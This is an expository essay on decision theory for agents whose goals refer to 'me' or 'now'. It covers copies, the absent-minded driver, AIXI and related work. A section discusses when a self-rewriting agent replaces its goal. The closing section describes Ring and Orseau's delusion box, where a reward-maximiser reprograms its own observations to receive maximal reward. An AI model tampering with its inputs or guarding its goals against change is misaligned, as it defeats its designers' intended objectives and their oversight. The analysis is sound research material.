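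Even an agent with consistent plans can rank worlds differently as time passes. *Dynamic Choice* adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which you wake up in hospital with amnesia. Either you had a painful ten-hour procedure yesterday, or you will have a painful nine-hour one tomorrow. Most people would hope for the ten-hour procedure, because it would be over, although a week earlier they would presumably have preferred the shorter one. Their ranking depends on what time it is, so it fails the condition on U(w,c). This usually does no harm, because nobody can choose between a past procedure and a future one. To act consistently, an agent needs to keep the same ranking across its centres only for the worlds it can still bring about.

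Preston Greene and Meghan Sullivan argue that a bias towards the future can still affect choices when people try to avoid regret. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, someone with this bias who chooses a long massage early on may later regret that it is over. If he regularly chooses shorter, later massages to avoid this regret, he gets less pleasure over his life.

### Worlds where the agent doesn't exist

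The condition on U(w,c) compares the values of worlds at different centres, so it assumes that each centre exists in every world. That assumption fails when the agent can choose whether to be copied. If Dai's agent decides against copying, the second copy never exists, so U has no value for that world at the second copy's centre.

Nolan's objection to Lewis is about gaps of this kind. On Lewis's account, wanting the Axis to lose the Second World War means wanting to be someone in whose world the Axis loses. Lewis himself noticed that this makes a saintly crusader who wants a world without avoidable misery oddly similar to a snob who wants to live in a better part of town, since both want to be in a nice place. Nolan thinks this gets the crusader wrong, because she wants there to be no misery whether or not she is around. Someone who only wants to live far from misery suffers from what Nolan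 calls "cosmic squeamishness".

Nolan also considers two worlds in which he never exists. In one, his parents are happy but can't have children, and in the other, kidnappers torture them to death before they can conceive him. He much prefers the first, although he has no position in either. Nolan's character Sadsack wants, more than anything, never to have existed. No possible individual has the property of not existing, so Lewis's account implies that nothing could satisfy Sadsack, even though plenty of worlds don't contain him. Jason Turner treats these as two forms of one problem, one involving desires about the world and the other desires about oneself.

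One reply Nolan discusses builds on Lewis's suspicion that a person's beliefs form a single map-like whole. Perhaps a whole system of desires would contain enough about the self to fill the gaps. Nolan answers that two people could agree about every world in which they might live and still disagree about whether an Axis victory would be bad in a world without them. Another reply relies on Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which the desirability of anything with probability zero is undefined. Since a rational agent is certain that it exists, it would have no desires about worlds without it. Nolan thinks a small amendment to the theory, allowing probabilities conditional on events of probability zero, would remove the difficulty.

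A more practical reply is that an agent making a choice already exists, so every outcome open to it contains it at some time. Ferrante similarly suggests that we may have no reason for any attitude to worlds in which we could neither live nor act. Nolan concedes that Lewis's model is adequate for many purposes, but thinks desires about such worlds still influence behaviour. Sadsack, for example, may resent his parents, or pay a fraud who claims to have a time machine that can erase people from history.

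The practical reply seems right about ordinary choices, and Nolan's examples of choice involve mistaken beliefs about what is possible. But it doesn't help with copying, because checking whether all the copies agree means considering worlds where some of them don't exist. Nolan suggests that a repair would have to represent an agent in worlds where it doesn't exist. One could add a blank centre, ∅, and assign a value U(w,∅) to each world w without the agent. For the crusader, this value could be v(w). But an egoist's goal ranks lives by how much pleasure they contain, which doesn't determine whether never existing is better or worse than a life with 3 units, so the designer has to decide.

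### Is a goal about "me" incoherent?

In the cases so far, goals about "me" have been unstable or incomplete. *Representation Invariance and Anti-Egoism* (McFadzean, 2025), a self-published paper that lists ChatGPT 5.2 as a co-author, goes much further. It argues that an agent that understands it could have copies can't coherently value its own survival for its own sake. The paper compares "me" to a coordinate system in physics. Physicists can put the origin anywhere, and no law of nature should depend on where they put it.

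McFadzean defines a relabelling as a change in the names of the entities in a model that leaves every prediction the same, apart from those that use words like "me". He assumes that a coherent agent doesn't change its valuation of a history of the world just because of a relabelling. Suppose a model contains two copies, A₁ and A₂, that are indistinguishable within the model. "Me" refers to A₁, and only A₁ survives. An egoist values this history at 1. If we swap the names, the survivor is called A₂. "Me" still refers to A₁, which now names the copy that doesn't survive, so the egoist values the history at 0. Since the physical world is the same in both cases, McFadzean concludes that egoism is incoherent.

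The premise is reasonable, but the swap is incomplete. If we are only changing names, we have to change them everywhere, including in the agent's record of which entity is "me". After a complete swap, "me" refers to A₂, A₂ is the survivor, and the value is still 1. If π is the relabelling, the premise supports

U(πw, πc) = U(w,c)

and an egoist's utility function satisfies this. McFadzean's proof applies π to the world and leaves c alone. It therefore compares the value of one world for A₁ with its value for A₂, and finds that they differ. Any egoist would agree.

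The same mistake is easy to see with real coordinates. If I am at kilometre 2 on a road and a shelter is at kilometre 5, the shelter is 3 km from me. If we add 10 to both numbers, I am at 12 and the shelter is at 15, still 3 km away. If we add 10 only to the shelter's number, we get a distance of 13 km, but that error doesn't show that "distance from me" is incoherent.

McFadzean could instead fix each name permanently to one individual, so that the swap describes a world where A₂ survives and A₁ dies. But then the two descriptions are of different possibilities, and the premise doesn't forbid A₁ from preferring one of them. The agent may also not know which copy it is. McFadzean gives such an agent three options: choose a referent for "me" arbitrarily, choose one at random, or remove "me" from its values. It could also assign a probability to being each copy, as Lewis's Lingens does with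 his possible identities in the library.

A rule can be the same for everyone and still refer to the person following it. For example, "Everyone should look after their own children" gives each parent a different task. Philip Pettit's *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability* (2000) argues that people who accept reasons of this kind can make them universal only by taking a "surprisingly relativistic stance". Both the reason for an option and the conclusion that it is right then hold only relative to the agent. This position is consistent, though it may be unwelcome in a moral theory.

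A companion piece, *Against the Recovery of Egoism* (2025), replies to six ways of rescuing egoism. Its best argument is against defining "me" as whatever is causally continuous with the present agent. If A splits into B and C, both are continuous with A, so continuity alone doesn't determine which of them A should care about. This gap in A's goal is why the share s in Dai's case needed a value from somewhere else. But A can fill the gap by caring about both, and after the split B can easily pick out B. The piece is less convincing when it objects that caring more about nearby events depends on a choice of coordinates, because distance from the agent doesn't.

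*From Parfit to Invariance* (2025) uses McFadzean's argument to conclude that nobody could align an AI system, meaning make it pursue the goals its designers intend, by appealing to its self-interest. Because the argument fails, it doesn't support this conclusion. McFadzean is right, however, that an agent without a privileged "me" need not be an altruist. For example, the robots with the impersonal goal care about two lamps but not about anyone's welfare.

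### Do such goals preserve themselves?

An agent that can rewrite itself usually has a reason to keep its goal, because a successor with a different goal would bring about less of what the agent wants now. Some people claim this reason is missing when a utility function depends on time or other context. Others object that an agent could want one thing on Monday and another on Tuesday without wanting to change this arrangement.

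Whether the objection succeeds depends on how the goal refers to time. Suppose a robot wants the North lamp lit on Monday and the South lamp lit on Tuesday. This goal is a single v(w) that refers to two dates. On Monday the robot wants the South lamp lit on Tuesday, so it has a reason to keep its goal overnight. Now suppose the robot only ever wants "the lamp beside me lit now". On Monday it doesn't care what happens on Tuesday, so it has no reason to protect its goal or to replace it. If someone moved the robot from North to South overnight, it could behave the same way with either goal, except when someone offered to rewrite that goal.

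An agent that cares about the future, but ranks outcomes differently from different centres, has a reason to replace its goal. On day 0, the agent that discounts by 1/(1 + delay) would like to fix the weights of days 5 and 6 at 1/6 and 1/7, to secure the 15 units. If it can't rewrite itself until day 5, it would rather fix them at 1 and 1/2 and take the 10 units. Similarly, Dai's agent would make both copies care about each other if it could rewrite itself before copying, but the chooser would see no benefit in this afterwards. The claim that context-dependent goals don't preserve themselves is therefore often right about the formula. But the agent replaces the formula to preserve its present ranking of worlds, so which ranking survives depends on when it can first rewrite itself.

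The agent also has to notice the problem, and the gain has to be large enough to justify the change. If its weights are nearly consistent, Lattimore and Hutter's bound implies there is little to gain. The agent that keeps putting off its reward would gain a great deal by changing, but it has no reason to change as long as it believes it will stop delaying at the next step.

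## Does expected utility still work when the agent is unsure where it is?

An agent whose goal mentions "me" or "now" may want to rewrite that goal before moving or waiting. An agent with an impersonal goal has no reason to do this, because v(w) ranks worlds the same way at every position. But to choose an act, it still has to combine v(w) with its beliefs, including any about where it is. The expected utility formula relies on the axiom of independence, which concerns lotteries that differ in only one prize.

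According to the axiom, if you prefer A to B, you should also prefer a lottery that gives A with probability p and some third prize C otherwise to one that gives B with probability p and C otherwise. The reverse should hold too. Writing ≻ for "is better than",

A ≻ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C

If you prefer tea to coffee, you should prefer a coin flip that gives you tea on heads and water on tails to one that gives you coffee on heads and water on tails. The water makes no difference because you never get it together with the tea or coffee. This is why an agent can work out the utility of an act in each possible world separately and then average the results.

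### Two copies and three buttons

In *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009), Wei Dai argued that this reasoning fails when p is the probability of being at a certain place. Two rooms can exist in the same world, unlike heads and tails on a single coin flip, so what happens in one room can change what happens in the other, or how much it matters.

In his example, someone copies you in your sleep, and you and your copy wake up in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and button B gives them vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to get a vaccine that works. Since you will both press the same button, you should press C. If exactly one vaccine works and each is equally likely to be the one, button C is certain to succeed, while buttons A and B each have a 50% chance.

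Dai tried to reach this answer by averaging over places. Let p be the probability that you are the original, so that pA + (1 − p)B means vaccine A for the original and vaccine B for the copy. Putting first A and then B in the place of C in the axiom gives

pA + (1 − p)A ≻ pB + (1 − p)A if and only if pA + (1 − p)B ≻ pB + (1 − p)B

The claim on the left, that you would rather both get vaccine A than get one of each, is false. The claim on the right, that you would rather get one of each than both get vaccine B, is true. So the axiom fails if the prizes are local outcomes like "I get vaccine A", whose value depends on what the other person gets. Dai could also have used global outcomes like "we both get vaccine A", which have a definite utility. But each button would then have the same outcome in both rooms, so p would no longer affect the choice.

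Several people in the discussion thought there was no problem. One turned the example into a game for two players in numbered rooms, who press "1", "2" or "my room number" and win $100 each if their numbers differ. Dai agreed that game theory handles this, because it allows for interactions between players, but noted that its solution doesn't use the probability of being in room 1. Others held that a complete description of a world must specify who you are in it. Lewis does this by adding a centre to the world, but that doesn't separate the two rooms, since what happens in each still matters to the person in the other.

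Another commenter attributed the difficulty to how the agent lists the possibilities. Two players with three options each have nine joint outcomes, and a utility function can assign any number to each. If we value each player's options separately and add the values, we can choose only six numbers. No choice of those six can express a desire for one vaccine of each kind, because B would need a higher value than A for the copy when the original gets A, and a lower one when the original gets B.

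In a third example, your first choice can physically affect the outcome of your second. You enter a room, press one of two buttons, forget everything and enter again. Button X pays $100 with probability p each time. Button Y pays $150 with probability p, but only if it hasn't paid already. Without a way to randomise, you press the same button on both visits, so X is worth 200p and Y is worth 150(2p − p²). Y is better when p is below 2/3, and X is better when p is above it. The independence axiom gives the same answer if we use the right probabilities. A press of X pays with probability p, but a press of Y pays with probability p(1 − p/2) on average over the two visits, since Y may have paid on the first. Independence therefore doesn't favour Y for every p, even though $150 is better than $100.

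In a much later exchange under the same post, Dai withdrew part of his argument. He had been assuming causal decision theory, in which you evaluate an act by what it would cause. Pressing C then seems to give you an even chance of either vaccine, so preferring C to both A and B violates independence. In evidential decision theory, you instead evaluate an act by what you should expect given that you do it. If you press C, you should expect your copy to press it too, which results in one vaccine of each kind. Preferring this outcome doesn't violate independence, because it isn't a gamble between "both get A" and "both get B". Dai now thinks the vaccine example counts more against causal decision theory than against independence, though he still thinks his point about physical interaction may stand.

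His concession seems right, and the game with buttons X and Y suggests that it also covers physical interaction. The axiom still holds if the prizes are whole worlds. But an agent can't give each place its own utility and average those utilities as if only one of the places were real.

### The absent-minded driver

Using whole worlds doesn't remove every difficulty. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a driver in a bar planning his way home. If he takes the first highway exit, he ends up in a disastrous area, which is worth 0. If he takes the second, he gets home, which is worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look the same, and he knows that when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

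If the driver can't randomise, he has to do the same thing at both junctions. Always exiting gets him 0 and always continuing gets him 1, so he plans to continue. But this plan takes him through both junctions, so when he comes to one he thinks he is equally likely to be at either. Exiting then seems to be worth 2, the average of 0 and 4, which is more than the 1 he gets by continuing. But if he decides to exit for this reason, he can infer that he would have exited at the first junction too, so he must be there now, where exiting is worth 0.

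Randomising gives him a better plan, but it doesn't remove the conflict. Suppose he continues with probability p at each junction. He takes the second exit with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This function peaks at p = 2/3, where its slope, 4 − 6p, is zero and the plan is worth 4/3. A driver who could tell the junctions apart would get 4. The driver in this problem gets only a third of that because he can face the same decision twice on one trip without being able to tell which time it is, which Piccione and Rubinstein call absentmindedness. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) proves that in a one-player problem with no chance events, other kinds of forgetting don't lower the best expected payoff.

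When the driver follows this plan, he always reaches the first junction and reaches the second on two-thirds of his trips. His credence α that he is at the first is therefore 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5. He now reconsiders p. At the first junction, continuing with probability p from there on is worth 4p − 3p². At the second it is worth p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p. His estimate is

(3/5)(4p − 3p²) + (2/5)(4 − 3p)

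which is highest at p = 1/3. The best p for any α is (7α − 3)/6α, or 0 if this is negative. It equals 2/3 only when α = 1, so the driver would stick to his plan only if he were sure that he hadn't passed a junction yet.

| Probability of continuing | Average payoff per trip | Estimate at a junction, with α = 3/5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 1.33 | 1.6 |
| 4/9 | 1.19 | 1.78 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 1.8 |
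| 0 | 0 | 1.6 |

A driver who acted on the revised estimate at every junction would lower his average from 4/3 to 1. He would also have to revise again, because with p = 1/3 his credence in the first junction rises to 3/4, which makes 1/2 the best p. The revisions settle at p = 4/9. Piccione and Rubinstein class only this strategy as time consistent, but it is worth less than the original plan.

The payoffs are 0, 4 and 1 throughout, and the driver learns nothing unexpected at the junction, since he was certain to reach one. The agent who chose between rewards on days 5 and 6 changed its mind because its weights on those days had changed. The driver's v(w) doesn't change, so the conflict must come from how he combines it with α.

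Oddly, the driver's estimate of his plan's value in the table rises from 1.33 to 1.6 when he reaches a junction. In *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry explain this using the example of a passenger who has no control over the car. The car exits with probability 1/2 at each junction, so at the start the passenger gives it a 1/4 chance of reaching the end of the road. At a junction he gives it 1/3. A $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car reaches the end therefore has an expected loss of $5 at the start and an expected gain of $3.33 at a junction. Both figures are correct. A passenger who buys a ticket at every junction gains $5 per trip on average, because he holds two tickets whenever the car reaches the end.

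The credence of 1/3 is right for bets that someone offers at each junction, but the driver's payoff comes only once per trip. A comment on Dai's essay *The Absent-Minded Driver* shows what happens if he ignores this. When α varies with p, his estimate at a junction becomes (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which is highest at p ≈ 0.53. This value of p is too low, because the average counts twice each trip that passes both junctions. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003) also concludes that the driver's evaluation of his strategy changes without giving him a good reason to abandon it.

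### Choosing at one junction only

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, agree that planning and acting involve different considerations but deny that there is a paradox. In their view, a driver at one junction controls only his choice there. He should expect to reason the same way at the other junction, but treat his choice at that junction as fixed when comparing his options.

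Suppose he continues with probability 2/3 at the other junction, and α is 3/5. If he is at the first junction, continuing leads to the second, where he gets 4 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3, an average of 2. So

value of exiting = (3/5)·0 + (2/5)·4 = 8/5

value of continuing = (3/5)·2 + (2/5)·1 = 8/5

The options tie, so he has no reason to depart from p = 2/3. No other probability has this property. If he continues with probability q at the other junction and α = 1/(1 + q), the value of continuing minus the value of exiting is

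(4 − 6q)/(1 + q)

He should therefore continue for certain if q is below 2/3, and exit for certain if q is above it.

The numerator is the slope of the planned value. A small increase in p has one effect at the first junction, which the driver always reaches, and another at the second, which he reaches with probability q. The slope weights these effects in the proportion 1 to q, and so do the driver's credences. When he changed p for both junctions at once, he counted the effect of his choice at the second junction twice, once as a consequence of his choice at the first and again through his credence that he was already at the second.

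The method also needs the right credence. Piccione and Rubinstein consider another plausible rule, which divides the probability of each trip equally among the junctions on it. That gives α = 2/3, so continuing is worth 5/3 and exiting only 4/3, and the driver would abandon the plan. The rule also leads an agent to accept bad bets. If a coin toss decides whether the agent will face a situation once or twice, the agent will always accept a bet that pays $1.10 if this is the only occasion and costs $1 otherwise. It then has equal chances of gaining $1.10 and of losing $2 by accepting the bet twice.

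Expected utility also handles Dai's vaccine game, where the probability of being the original now matters. If you expect the other person to press C, pressing C yourself is certain to succeed. Pressing A gives you different vaccines only if you are the original. With p = 1/2, pressing A succeeds with probability 3/4, so C is better.

In his essay on the driver, Dai objects that the method is more complicated than planning and less reliable. If the driver can't randomise, no choice passes the test, although always continuing is clearly the better plan. When several choices pass, some may be worse than others. Suppose the two robots get 3 if both lamps are lit, 2 if both are dark and 0 otherwise. A robot that expects the other to wait should also wait, so both may wait and get 2. Dai would have the driver recompute the best plan at each junction and carry it out, which is roughly what updateless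 decision theory recommends.

Piccione and Rubinstein accept holding the other junction fixed as a possible assumption, but not as the only correct one. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they ask why a driver should regard a change of mind as a single event when he knows he may soon face identical circumstances. They also criticise Itzhak Gilboa's proposal to treat the driver as two agents. The two-agent game has an extra solution, in which one agent exits and the other continues. This solution is worth 2 on average, which the real driver can't achieve.

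In a further version of the problem, the driver can rewrite himself. A program computes how he should randomise, and he can either run it or replace it with one that continues with some other probability at this junction and any later one. Suppose the program continues with probability 2/3 and the replacement with probability 1/3. If he assumes that he kept the program at any earlier junction, replacing it seems to be worth 1.8 and keeping it only 1.6. Intuitively, though, a rational driver should keep a rational program.

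However, the offer gives the driver an option he didn't have before, since replacing the program at the second junction makes him more likely to exit there than he was at the first. If he replaces it with probability r whenever he has the chance, his average payoff is

4/3 + r/3 − 2r²/3

which is highest at r = 1/4, where it equals 1.375. So the best advance plan would itself include replacing the program a quarter of the time, and the driver's wish to replace it doesn't show that 2/3 was wrong in the original problem.

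Piccione and Rubinstein also suggest a more general explanation. In Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory, the states an agent is uncertain about do not depend on what it does. "I am at the second junction" breaks this condition, because whether the driver gets there depends on what he does at the first. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) similarly argues that classical decision theory can allow for a driver who can't tell two junctions apart, though the usual model of his situation, in which he passes through the same information twice, may be hard to interpret within it.

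Planning and acting do not always agree. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that the best plan always passes the one-junction test, given their credences, but they assume that an agent's information divides its possible positions into groups that don't overlap. Board, in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, drops this assumption and constructs a counterexample. The groups would overlap if, for example, a driver recognised the first junction when he was at it but couldn't rule it out when he was at the second.

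### When the other decision-maker is not a copy

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) investigates how far the one-junction method extends. "CDT" is causal decision theory, and the "ex ante optimal policy" is the best plan made in advance. The paper starts from Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, since their contents are already fixed. But an agent choosing its policy in advance would prefer to take only the closed box.

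Suppose the predictor works by simulating the agent. The agent should then wonder whether it is in the simulation, where its choice determines what goes into the box. If it gives this a credence of 1/2, taking only the closed box is better by

(1/2)·$1,000,000 − (1/2)·$1,000 = $499,500

so causal decision theory now recommends the best advance plan.

The exact credence matters more when the predictor is less reliable. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin, fills the box at random on heads, and simulates the agent on tails, which makes it right 75% of the time. The agent decides once on heads and twice on tails, once in the simulation and once outside it. The Sleeping Beauty problem has the same structure, and philosophers disagree about the credences. Counting every decision equally, as the driver does, gives a 1/3 probability of being in the simulation. Keeping the probability of tails at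 1/2 and dividing it equally between the two decisions gives 1/4.

With the usual sums, the agent takes only the closed box under either credence, but the two credences lead to different choices if the visible box holds $400,000. In advance, taking only the closed box is then worth $750,000 and taking both is worth $650,000. With a credence of 1/3 in being the simulation, the agent values taking only the closed box about $67,000 more than taking both. Multiplying this by the average number of decisions, 1.5, gives the $100,000 difference between the plans. With a credence of 1/4, the agent values taking only the closed box $50,000 less than taking both, so it takes both.

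Cooper and colleagues generalise this to any number of "dependants", parts of the environment whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy. If the agent cooperates with probability p, a dependant cooperates with probability F(p). In one example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora must each decide whether to testify against the other. Theodora decides twice, because a drug makes her forget the first time, and for each of her decisions

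F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Dorothea can model this as Theodora running three simulations of her, then doing what most of them do with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6. The model has six simulated decisions and one real one, so Dorothea gives a probability of 1/7 to being the real Dorothea.

Exact simulations like this exist only when F is a certain kind of polynomial. If F is merely continuous, a series of simulations can approximate it, and the best plans for the approximate problems converge to best plans for the real one. If F is differentiable, the agent can assign credences without imagining simulations, using a rule that Cooper and colleagues call Generalised Generalised Thirding. They prove that, with these credences, causal decision theory endorses the best advance plans, though, as with the driver, it may also endorse plans that aren't best.

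The results assume that the agent can randomise and that, once the policies are fixed, each decision is an independent random draw. Cooper and colleagues show that the independence assumption is necessary. They also show that in some problems where F jumps, no reasonable theory of self-locating belief always makes causal decision theory compatible with the best advance plan.

A jump causes trouble if, for example, a predictor fills the closed box whenever the agent's probability of taking only that box is at least 1/2. The best plan is to set the probability at exactly 1/2, which secures the $1,000,000 and, half the time, the $1,000 in the visible box as well. A causal decision theorist will randomise only if the two acts tie. If taking only the closed box in the simulation would fill it and taking both would leave it empty, the acts tie when the agent's credence that it is being simulated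 is 1/1001. If the visible box held $2,000, the best plan would be the same but the credence would have to be 1/501, even though the amount of money in a box shouldn't affect the agent's belief about where it is.

Recent work uses the one-junction method for computation. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) develops algorithms and benchmarks for agents that forget, and handles absentmindedness with causal decision theory and a matching rule for beliefs. This work also applies to teams, because a group that shares a goal but can't share information is formally like one forgetful agent. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) studies a negotiator who can't tell which round she is in. The same strategies are in equilibrium whether she plans in advance or decides during play, so one can find them without specifying her beliefs about which round she is in.

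### Credence or concern?

If an agent can find the best policy without a credence about its position, one may wonder what the credence is for. In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) argues that some of these credences only encode the agent's practical goals. She distinguishes superficial from pure self-locating uncertainty. Someone who wakes without an alarm and wonders what time it is has the superficial kind, because each possible waking time belongs to a different possible world. Evidence about how long people sleep can guide that person's credences. If someone makes an exact duplicate of Dr Evil, and both wake up wondering which one they are, their uncertainty is pure, because both positions are in the same world and no physical process decided which of them would be "me".

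Adlam illustrates her argument with five copies who go into a coma for a year. The experimenters assign them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 and feed each in proportion to her number. On waking, before they can tell how heavy they are, all five must place the same bet on "my number". If they want the most winnings in total, they should bet on 1, since two of them will win. But suppose they care about each copy in proportion to her mass, and they expect the copy with the number 10 to end up more than twice as heavy as a copy with the number 1. Then they should bet on 10, because her win counts for more than the other two wins together. In general, if the copies give weight c_i to the winnings of copy i, they should bet as if their credence in being copy i were

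p_i = c_i / Σc_j

where the sum covers all the copies. Once they have chosen the weights, they have nothing left to find out. A gambler who wants to win as much as possible on a coin, by contrast, still has to investigate how often it lands heads. Adlam concludes that practical rationality can't require any particular credences in pure cases, except perhaps that they obey the laws of probability.

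Defenders of such credences can reply that we should aim for true beliefs as well as winning bets. For instance, Adam Elga's principle of indifference requires an agent to give equal credence to being each of several observers who are in the same world and have identical experiences. Adlam answers that we cannot call a rule a good way of reaching true beliefs until we specify whom it should be good for, and that this choice again fixes the credences. She also doubts that indifference is a basic principle of reason, because even in ordinary cases its answers depend on how one divides up the possibilities.

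Another reply is that some goals don't include the weights. If each copy wants only her own winnings, U(w,c) gives the value of every outcome for every copy but doesn't determine how much each position should count when she doesn't know which copy she is. Her weights must then come from something other than her concern for the other copies. This is a fair objection to the claim that the credences merely restate a goal, but it doesn't show that one set of weights is more rational than the rest.

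Adlam sets aside cases that mix the two kinds of uncertainty, as the driver's does. The two junctions belong to the same world if he passes the first, but chance determines whether he passes it. He isn't free to choose his weights, because he cares only about the final payoff. If he treats the other junction as fixed at p = 2/3, exiting is worth 4(1 − α) and continuing is worth 1 + α, so he will keep to his plan only if α is 3/5. If he instead assumes that his choice settles what he does at both junctions, he will keep to it only if α is 1. The credence that supports the best plan therefore depends on which decisions he thinks he is making, even though his goal is the same in both cases.

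## Can the utility function be defined on what the agent observes?

The driver's credence mattered because his payoff depended on where the car ended up. A designer might avoid questions about the agent's location by giving it a goal about its own inputs. A robot whose goal is about what its camera shows can tell how well it is doing without knowing which room it is in, because it always has access to the camera's images.

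*Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, an essay that assumes a sharp boundary between an agent and its environment, sorts utility functions by what they assign value to. An environment-based agent values states of the environment, the usual example being a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical machine that maximises the number of paperclips. An observation-based agent values what it perceives, like a game-playing program that values seeing a high score. An internal-based agent values its own internal states, such as being happy. An action-based agent values its own actions, like the essay's "twitch-bot", which values only twitching. Agents can also mix these types. For example, a utilitarian who refuses to break certain rules values both states of the environment and her own actions.

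For some simple agents, every state of the environment looks different, so it makes no difference whether we say they value the state or the observation. The distinction matters for the robots in North and South because their rooms look the same.

### AIXI's rule

AIXI has a goal of the observation-based kind. In each cycle k it takes an action a_k, then receives an observation o_k and a number r_k, its reward. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the whole agent in one line:

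a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] · Σ_{q : U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1r_1…o_mr_m} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The equation is easiest to read from the right. U is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Each program q stands for a possible environment, which takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. The length of q in bits is ℓ(q), and each extra bit halves the program's weight. The last sum adds up the weights of all the programs that would respond to the actions a_1…a_m with exactly the observations and rewards o_1r_1…o_mr_m. This excludes programs that contradict the observations and rewards AIXI has already received.

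The square bracket contains the total reward from now until the end of the agent's lifetime, m. The remaining sums average over the inputs that might arrive, and each "max" represents the agent choosing the best action after seeing the earlier inputs. The "arg max" gives the first action of the best plan.

Suppose only two programs still fit AIXI's observations, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter one has four times the weight, so AIXI in effect gives it a probability of 80%. If one action earns a reward of 1 only if the shorter program is right, and another earns 1 only if the longer one is right, AIXI takes the first because its expected reward is 0.8, compared with 0.2 for the second.

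No symbol in the formula stands for the agent or its location. The actions go into q and the inputs come out, and q need not contain anything corresponding to the agent's body. If a robot's lever always lights the lamp in front of it, a short program can predict this equally well in North and South without representing either room.

Position matters only if it affects the inputs. Suppose the robots will eventually look out of a window, and the views differ. A program that simulates the whole building then has to specify which camera's images to print (a simple case of a bridge hypothesis). "This building, seen from North" and "this building, seen from South" are two different programs, and if they are equally long, AIXI gives them equal weight. The probability p that the robots needed is still present as a ratio between the weights of programs. AIXI needs no separate kind of belief about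 its position because its hypotheses are already about its inputs.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces the sum of rewards with any continuous function of the history of actions and inputs, meaning that a long enough initial part of the history determines the utility to any desired precision. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. For example, if an agent can press a button only once, and pressing it at step t gives a reward of 1 − 1/t, it is always better to wait one more step. The function usually has to be bounded too. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) shows that, under assumptions that de Blanc mostly considers plausible, an unbounded utility function over perceptions leaves the expected utility of every policy undefined.

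### One function, different worlds

In one sense, a utility function over inputs is as stable as it could be. Two agents with the same function u and the same history h assign the same utility u(h), wherever they are. But we can also ask which worlds each agent wants. Let h(w,c) be the history that the agent at centre c receives in world w. Its utility function is then

U(w,c) = u(h(w,c))

A utility function defined on what the agent observes is indexical, because different agents in the same world can receive different inputs. Suppose each robot gets a reward of 1 when its own camera shows a lit lamp and 0 otherwise. The robot in North then prefers a world where only the North lamp is lit to one where only the South lamp is lit, and the robot in South has the opposite preference. Their rankings are guaranteed to agree only if they would receive the same inputs in every world.

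The same test applies to the other kinds of goal:

| Kind of goal | Example | Do the robots in North and South want the same worlds? |
|---|---|---|
| Environment-based | The North lamp is lit | Yes |
| Environment-based | The lamp beside me is lit | No |
| Observation-based | My camera shows a lit lamp | No |
| Internal-based | My memory contains a record of a lit lamp | No |
| Action-based | I pull my lever | No |

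Goals about observations, internal states or actions refer to those of a particular agent, so a copy's goal is about the copy. Only a goal about the environment can be impersonal, and only if the designer describes the environment without referring to the agent.

Moving an observation-based agent does not change what it wants. A robot that is in North on Monday and expects to wake up in South on Tuesday already wants Tuesday's camera images to show a lit lamp, and it will still want this on Tuesday. Waiting does not change what the agent wants either if the lifetime m is a fixed date, because AIXI then gives every remaining reward a constant weight of 1. But some versions of the agent always look a fixed number of steps ahead, so rewards that were once too distant to count gain a weight of 1 as time passes. This violates Lattimore and Hutter's condition for consistent plans. Their agent that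 never collects its reward is one of these versions, and it looks one step ahead.

Copying is harder to fit into the formula. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that an agent no longer has well-defined input and output channels if its environment contains copies of it. Each of AIXI's programs prints a single sequence of inputs, so before the copying, some programs predict the inputs of one copy and some predict those of the other. Once the copies' inputs differ, each copy discards the programs that predicted the other's inputs. Like Dai's chooser, it then has no reason to care what happens to the other copy.

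### Changing the inputs

If a robot only wants its camera to show a lit lamp, it can tape a photograph of one over the lens. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau examine this possibility with an imaginary device called a delusion box. The box sits between the environment and the agent's sensors. With each action, the agent can also send the box a program d, which turns the observation from the environment into the one the agent receives. At first, d passes everything through unchanged.

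An agent that maximises reward can program the box to output the highest reward, 1, at every step. Let P be its probability that the box exists, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most r̄ if the box exists and 1 if it doesn't, or P·r̄ + (1 − P) overall. So the agent will use the box at the latest when

P > 1/(2 − r̄)

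If the agent expects an average reward of 0.5 by honest means, it needs to be about 67% sure that the box exists. If it expects 0.9, it needs to be about 91% sure. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become that sure.

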